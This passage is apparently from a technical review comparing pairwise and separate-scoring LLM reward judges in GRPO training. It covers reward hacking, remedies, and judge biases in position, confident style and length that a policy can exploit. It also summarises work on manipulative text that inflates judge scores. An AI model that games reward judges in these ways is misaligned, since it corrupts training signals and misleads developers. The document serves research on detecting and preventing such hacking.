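Whether IRPM matches pairwise judges depends on which judges and how much compute. In a lay summary, Song and colleagues write that it matches strong pairwise methods with a fraction of the compute. In the paper, it averages 77.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 81.8% for the best pairwise judge they list. Averaging eight scores per output raised IRPM to 81.4%, partly by cutting the share of ties from 8.2% to 0.47%. But scoring eight outputs eight times each takes 64 calls, while comparing every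 pair once takes 28, so at that accuracy IRPM no longer saves compute for small groups.

Song and colleagues also used IRPM to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy's accuracy on parts of MMLU-Pro, a test with fixed answers, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%. That was higher than training with a Bradley–Terry model or with RRM, a pairwise judge that made 32 comparisons per prompt, while IRPM made eight calls. When four IRPM scores were averaged per output, the policy reached 56.6%, which was also higher than training with RM-R1, a second pairwise judge. Style alone is unlikely to raise accuracy on a test with fixed answers, so these results are good evidence that a judge that scores outputs separately can train a competitive policy. However, the judges were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring separately.

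Scoring outputs side by side seems to have some value of its own. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a paper on generating driving scenes, compares two reward models that judge images of vehicles and write no text. Both use the same frozen image model to extract features. The one that read two images together predicted preferences correctly 95% of the time on test images, compared with 91% for the one that scored them separately.

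### Remedies that keep separate scoring

If scoring outputs separately leads to reward hacking, developers can replace the scorer, correct its scores during training, give suspicious scores less weight, or limit the reward for very high scores.

Baldo and colleagues correct the scores with a changing list of penalties. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and may add a penalty for one of them. A second model checks every output against the list, and the output loses 0.5 points for each habit found. The system removes a penalty once the sampled outputs no longer trigger it.

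| Benchmark | Training reward | Peak | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak on both tasks and reduced the later decline by about 60%, but some over-optimisation probably remained.

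This method can catch a type of exploit that a joint scorer may miss. The 32 outputs come from 16 prompts, so the language model can detect that unrelated stories all mention galaxies. A joint scorer compares outputs to a single prompt, so if they all mention galaxies, it has no output without them for comparison. But like any penalty under GRPO, this one must be applied while some outputs still don't mention galaxies.

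In two other experiments from the study, neither better-targeted data nor giving the reward model more of the policy's writing was enough to prevent hacking. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs aimed at the known exploits to the reward model's original 30,000. Its test accuracy barely changed (78.5% to 78.6%), and the new policy found mostly different exploits. They also trained on conversations in which the reward model's input included up to three of the policy's earlier replies as well as the one being scored. This input could reveal repeated habits, but the counselling score still peaked and fell.

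Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, instead reduce the influence of scores that a second judge doesn't support. Each output receives a training score and a second score, and D is the amount by which the first exceeds the second. In their medical experiment, the output's weight is

w = exp(−2 × max(0, D/0.1 − 1.645)).

An output with a gap of 0.1 keeps its full weight, one with a gap of 0.2 has a weight of about 0.49, and one with a gap of 0.3 has about 0.07.

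The timing of this step matters under GRPO because an inflated score raises the group's mean and lowers the other outputs' advantages. Suppose seven outputs correctly receive a reward of 0 and an eighth wrongly receives a high one. Standard GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of −0.38, and shrinking the eighth output's advantage afterwards doesn't change theirs. STAR-GRPO applies the weights before it calculates the group's baseline, so if the eighth output has a weight of 0.07, the advantages of the other seven can't exceed 0.01 in size.

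Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, using one language model to score answers against rubrics and another to provide the second score. A third model, not used in training, scored the STAR-GRPO policy at 0.317 and the ordinary GRPO policy at 0.271, so the method improved quality. The gap between the training judge's score and this independent score fell from 0.294 to 0.232, but about four-fifths of it remained.

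*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) limits what a very high score can earn. Its method, Preference As Reward, compares the output's score r with the scores of M reference outputs:

reward = average over the M references of σ(r − r_ref).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward is the output's average probability of beating a reference. With one reference that scores 2, raising an output's score from 2 to 4 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 8 to 12 adds only 0.0024. Raising an already high score therefore earns little extra reward. GRPO could undo this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the rest of the group scored just as high, the standard deviation would be tiny, and dividing by it would make a gap of 0.0024 count as much as a large one.

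Neither Baldo and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues compared their remedy with a joint scorer, so we don't know which helps more. The approaches can also be combined. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a production system for chat characters, trains the policy on separate scores but evaluates it with both a separate scorer and a pairwise model. The pairwise model serves as a second check for reward hacking and helps choose between versions. A comparative judge is useful here because it is outside the training loop, so the policy is not learning to exploit it directly.

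### The missing over-optimisation test

A decisive test would train a joint scorer and a separate scorer from the same base model on the same labels, with either both or neither writing out reasoning before scoring. It would then optimise identical policies against each scorer with increasing strength, while a gold judge measured true quality. No such experiment has been found.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the closest comparison, between a discriminative scorer that reads one response and a generative scorer that reads several, both trained on the same five preference datasets. Each scorer then supplied the rewards for chat prompts in GRPO training, which also included maths and coding problems with automatic checks. The training had no KL penalty, so little kept the policy near its starting point. The table shows AlpacaEval scores.

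| Starting policy | Before GRPO | Separate scorer | Joint scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base model | 41.61 | 36.40 | 42.24 |
| Fine-tuned version | 14.53 | 28.32 | 39.38 |

The joint scorer produced the better policy both times, by 6 and 11 points. When training started from the base model, the separate scorer made the policy worse at following instructions, as reward hacking would. But Lu and colleagues report only final results, so they don't show whether the reward rose as quality fell. The joint scorer also generated text and was more accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models (83.55% against 79.68%), so either difference could explain its lead.

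A scorer that ranks outputs more accurately may give a better policy at one stopping point and still be exploitable later, so final scores can't show whether joint scoring resists over-optimisation. That would require a smaller decline in gold reward late in training, not just a larger early gain. Fitting Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold-reward curve to matched runs with joint and separate scoring would distinguish the two. Two more runs, one with the separate scorer's scores converted to ranks and one with fixed anchors, would show whether any reduction in the decline depends on scoring the group's outputs together.

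## Biases of comparative judges in tests and in large training runs

Without a controlled test of over-optimisation, the known errors of comparative judges are the best guide to what a policy might exploit. When a judge reads outputs together, their order, their style and the content of the other outputs can affect how it judges each one. Experiments in which the same judge evaluates the same outputs together and separately suggest that comparison makes it less likely to favour nonsensical text but more likely to favour a confident or elaborate style.

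### The order of the outputs

A judge that compares two outputs has to read one of them first. When Jia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to write training examples for their pairwise judge, it gave the first text the higher score in about 60% of cases. They corrected for this in three stages:

1. They took 1,000 pairs and showed Claude each pair in both orders. They kept a pair only if Claude agreed with the recorded preference both times, which left 500 pairs.
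2. They fine-tuned their own judge on both orders of these pairs, after which it favoured the second text. Reinforcement learning on an equal mix of orders brought the share of verdicts for the first text back towards 50%.
3. That share still swung from one training batch to the next, so they gave more weight to correct verdicts that went against the current imbalance. If 60% of a batch's verdicts favour the first text, the rule multiplies the advantage of a correct verdict for the first text by 0.8, and of one for the second text by 1.2. The swings became visibly smaller.

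*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* attributes a judge's position bias to its pretrained weights. Its judge trains on both orders of every pair, with a penalty when the two verdicts disagree. During policy training, the reward is the average win probability over both orders, so two identical responses each receive exactly 0.5. *J1* (2025) instead rewards a judge during its own training for reaching the same verdict in both orders.

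Position bias can be severe in judges without such training. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 pairwise judgements from four families of open-weight models, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the researchers swapped the order of the outputs. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate this high. If a judge picks output A with probability p in either order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

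Those were older models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and reports an average position bias of only 0.020 for three recent Claude models. The two studies measure the bias differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but some newer judges clearly have little position bias. The bias can also be modest when a judge compares five responses in one call. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the response in a given position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, where an unbiased judge would average 20%.

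However, a benchmark can understate position bias in training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that this bias is strongest when responses are close in quality, as they often are within a GRPO group.

Close pairs also produce unstable verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of a pair's verdicts went against the majority for that pair. When the judges scored the responses separately, the two scores in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. On average, a pair needed 11 verdicts for their majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50.

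A policy can't control where its output appears, so position bias mostly adds noise to the rewards if the software randomises the order. A bias towards a particular style is much easier to exploit because the policy controls how it writes.

### A confident style

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether comparison makes judges more susceptible to style. They first recorded which of two responses to MT-Bench conversation tasks each judge preferred. Another language model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change its content. On average, the judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared the two responses directly, but in only 9% when they scored them separately.

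In a second experiment, the judges were asked to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions, which a program could verify. Both responses followed every instruction, so the correct verdict was a tie. The table shows the results of both experiments as percentages.

| Judge | Switched, separate | Switched, pairwise | Correct ties, separate | Correct ties, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
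| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3 | 32.8 | 84.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8 | 37.8 | 93.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2 | 38.0 | 86.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9 | 32.3 | 88.0 | 7.3 |

The pairwise verdicts combined both orders, so position bias can't explain the gap. But the high tie rates suggest that separate scoring is less swayed by style partly because its scores are coarse. Equal scores can't show a slight preference for confidence or a slight difference in quality. The rewriting may also have improved some MT-Bench responses, and no program could check their quality to rule this out.

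A third experiment avoids both problems because one response was objectively worse. Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed all three formatting instructions with an assertive one that broke some of them. When the assertive response broke one or two instructions, the pairwise accuracy of the two larger judges fell sharply, while their separate scores stayed about as accurate. This is the best evidence that comparison can amplify a bias towards style.

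*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that the better protocol depends on the outputs. The study tested judges on 1,131 human verdicts from MT-Bench and on 319 adversarial pairs, in which one response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows percentage agreement with the human verdicts.

| Judge | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, pairwise | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, pairwise |
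|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

On the adversarial pairs, comparing outputs did 16 points worse than scoring them separately for the weakest judge, but only 2 points worse for the strongest. On MT-Bench, the separate judges wrote a score directly, whereas on the adversarial pairs the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which gives finer distinctions. Some of the advantage of comparison on MT-Bench may therefore come from coarse separate scores.

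Asking the pairwise judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict lowered adversarial accuracy for all four models in the table. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge accurately described the weaknesses of the worse but more appealing response and still chose it.

PRePair, a proposed remedy, has the judge assess each response separately and then compare the two using those assessments. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, level with separate scoring, and GPT-4o's from 85.9% to 86.2%. On MT-Bench, both models remained more accurate with PRePair than with separate scoring. A joint scorer such as GRRM could do the same, but it would need an extra call for each output.

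### Deliberate manipulation

*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) tested text designed to mislead the judge and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The manipulation raised average separate scores from 2.9–3.9 to 4.3–4.7 out of 5. Under pairwise comparison, it raised the average chance of winning from 50% to only 51–57%. These figures use different scales, but the resulting ranks are comparable, and nearly every manipulated text ranked first under separate scoring.

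Raina and colleagues suggest that separate scoring fails when unfamiliar text happens to trigger a high score, whereas to win a comparison the same text would have to look better than the ordinary text beside it. Their evidence that comparison protects against this failure comes from a single judge with 3 billion parameters, because they tested the larger judges only on separate scoring.

The three studies can all be right because they test different errors. Judges favor a confident tone in ordinary text, and a plainer response beside it makes that tone more noticeable. Text that earns an undeserved high score looks worse beside a normal answer. Several failures under separate scoring in the training experiments were of this second kind, including gibberish and strings of exclamation marks. Comparison may stop a policy from learning to write nonsense while encouraging it to sound confident,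 which is harder for developers to notice.

### Tests from 2026

No published study appears to have repeated these distraction tests on the strongest judges of late 2026, but several newer studies cover parts of the question. *Reliability without Validity* measured a pairwise bias towards longer responses of less than 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which added filler to responses, found much larger effects. Two Gemini models and Llama favoured the padded responses by 0.24 to 0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. Because the size of the bias depends on how researchers measure it and its direction depends on the judge, a developer should test the judge that will supply the rewards.

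Speech judges show the pattern that Tripathi and colleagues found in text judges. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one judge gave speech the same average score at two volumes but chose the louder version in 59% of direct comparisons. Judges also chose speech with richer content in 57% to 85% of comparisons, although they did not consistently give it higher scores when scoring each output separately.

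*PersEvalBench* (2026) clearly shows the trade-off between ties and errors. Five judges assessed 403 pairs in which one response used a user's history appropriately and the other did not. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, they ordered 63.0% of the pairs correctly, tied on 35.9%, and ordered about 1% incorrectly. When they compared the two responses directly, they were right on 89.0% of the pairs and wrong on about 11%.

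Comparison resolved most of the ties but gave about ten times as many wrong verdicts as separate scoring. If a correct verdict helps training as much as a wrong one hurts it, comparison still has the higher net score, 78 points to 62. But if the wrong verdicts share a cause, such as a preference for one style, a policy could learn to produce more of the outputs the judge gets wrong.

On other tasks, neither comparison nor separate scoring is clearly better. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant overall difference between the two in agreement with human labels, partly because many judges gave every response the same score when scoring separately. When a judge did vary its scores, separate scoring could be better. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement on coherence was 0.353 with separate scores and 0.245 with comparisons,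 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives strong evidence that comparison is more reliable than separate scoring, meaning that repeated evaluations would give more similar results. With 12 systems and four judges, even the low estimates of pairwise reliability (0.934 and 0.824) were higher than the best that separate scoring could reach with any number of test items (0.600 to 0.798). But a reliable judge isn't necessarily accurate. A judge that always chose the more confident response would be perfectly reliable and easy to exploit.

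### When one output affects how a judge reads the others

When a judge ranks three or more outputs together, changing one output can reverse the order of two others. Scoring each output separately rules out this error. Tripathi and colleagues tested for the error in two Llama 3 models, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses. Each model ranked responses A and B with C, then again with D in place of C.

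| Judge | A and B reversed, third response last | A and B reversed, third response first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, and some may be improvements. In the restaurant-discount example, a third translation with the right discount could help a judge see which of the other two is wrong. The reversal rates are therefore a rough upper limit on harmful context effects in these two models. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) also found that adding or removing irrelevant alternatives significantly changes models' preferences.

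Adding a near-copy of an existing option seems to change a comparative judge's choice more often than adding an unrelated option. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among listed options, by having it classify banking queries. Adding one unrelated or merely similar option changed Jev's top choice for 5% to 6% of queries, while adding a near-copy changed it for 15%. On contested queries, the rates were 14% to 16% and 31%, respectively. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the new choices must have helped about as often as they hurt. Jev was choosing among categories rather than grading outputs, so the rates may not carry over to reward models. But GRPO groups often contain close calls and near-copies, the conditions under which Jev's choices changed most.

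The text of one output can also influence how a judge reads another, and a joint scorer always reads outputs together. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated an agent's answer with and without the messages from the other agents it had worked with. Seeing the messages led some judges to rate the same answer higher and others to rate it lower.

Under GRPO, an output gains when the rest of its group scores lower, so if a joint scorer lets one output affect the others' scores, the policy could learn to exploit this. Because the policy writes each output without seeing the others, it would have to learn text that lowers most competitors' scores regardless of their content. None of the training experiments shows a policy doing this, but none was designed to detect it. Researchers could check by keeping one output fixed, grouping it with outputs from earlier and later in training,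 and seeing whether it scores lower alongside the later ones.

Judging each pair in a separate call prevents other outputs from changing the verdict on A and B, but those outputs can still change the order of A and B in the final ranking. Suppose A beats B but loses to C and D, while B beats C and D. A's win rate is then 1/3 and B's is 2/3, so B ranks higher despite losing to A.

### Reports from large training runs

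Several laboratories have used comparative judges to train large models. Their technical reports describe which methods they kept and which problems they met, but rarely include a matching run that scored outputs separately. A successful model therefore shows that a comparative judge can work at scale, but not that it worked better than separate scoring would have.

*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a ByteDance report, makes the most direct claim in favor of comparison. For tasks such as creative writing, its judge compares two responses, and the probability of a "yes" or "no" verdict becomes the reward. The report says this made training more stable, especially in runs that also included problems with checkable answers, possibly because the judge gave fewer extreme scores. It also says direct comparison keeps the judge from focusing too much on irrelevant details, whereas Tripathi and colleagues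 found that comparison made judges more responsive to irrelevant style. The report's section on reward models gives no figures that would settle the disagreement.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives the most detailed account of a bias that appeared during training. For open-ended tasks, the judge compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward of −1, 0 or 1. In the judge's training data, the developers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed. They also added adversarial examples and responses of many lengths to counter the judge's preference for long responses. Yet tests before training often failed to show whether the policy would learn to exploit length.

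MiniMax's main defence was to monitor output length during training and recalibrate the judge immediately if responses grew longer without solving more tasks or reasoning better. The report shows that a carefully balanced comparative judge is not enough to prevent this kind of reward hacking. It doesn't establish that comparison caused the bias, because it discusses length bias in generative reward models generally, and MiniMax also used such models to check answers against known solutions.

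*Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports a different length problem. The judge compared each response with the next one in a circle, so eight responses needed eight comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Responses grew rapidly during training, but mostly in the policy's reasoning, which the judge was not given. NVIDIA therefore distinguishes this growth from reward hacking. The judge can't have rewarded the extra reasoning directly, although longer reasoning might have led to answers that it rated higher.

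NVIDIA's solution adjusts rewards within each group to favour shorter responses, and gives concise responses an extra bonus only if their quality is high. The length adjustments average zero across the group, so a hard problem that needs a long answer doesn't lower every reward. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) switched to comparing every pair in the group but kept these controls, so NVIDIA evidently wasn't confident that comparing more pairs made a separate length control unnecessary.

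Other laboratories compare responses with a fixed reference, which is much like the anchors in *RRC*. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) converts the judge's confidence that a response beats the reference into a win rate. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes a model from the online retailer Shopee, gives a reward of 1 if the response is at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise.

The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that replacing the worst reference with the best raised the correlation between judges' rankings of models and human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Middling references work best because nearly every response gets the same result against a very strong or very weak one.

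*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) adds controlled evidence for MiniMax's warning about tests run before training. A policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge was at 542 at the same step. In a separate test of judges saved at different stages of their own training, the judge that was most accurate on fixed outputs did not produce the best policy.
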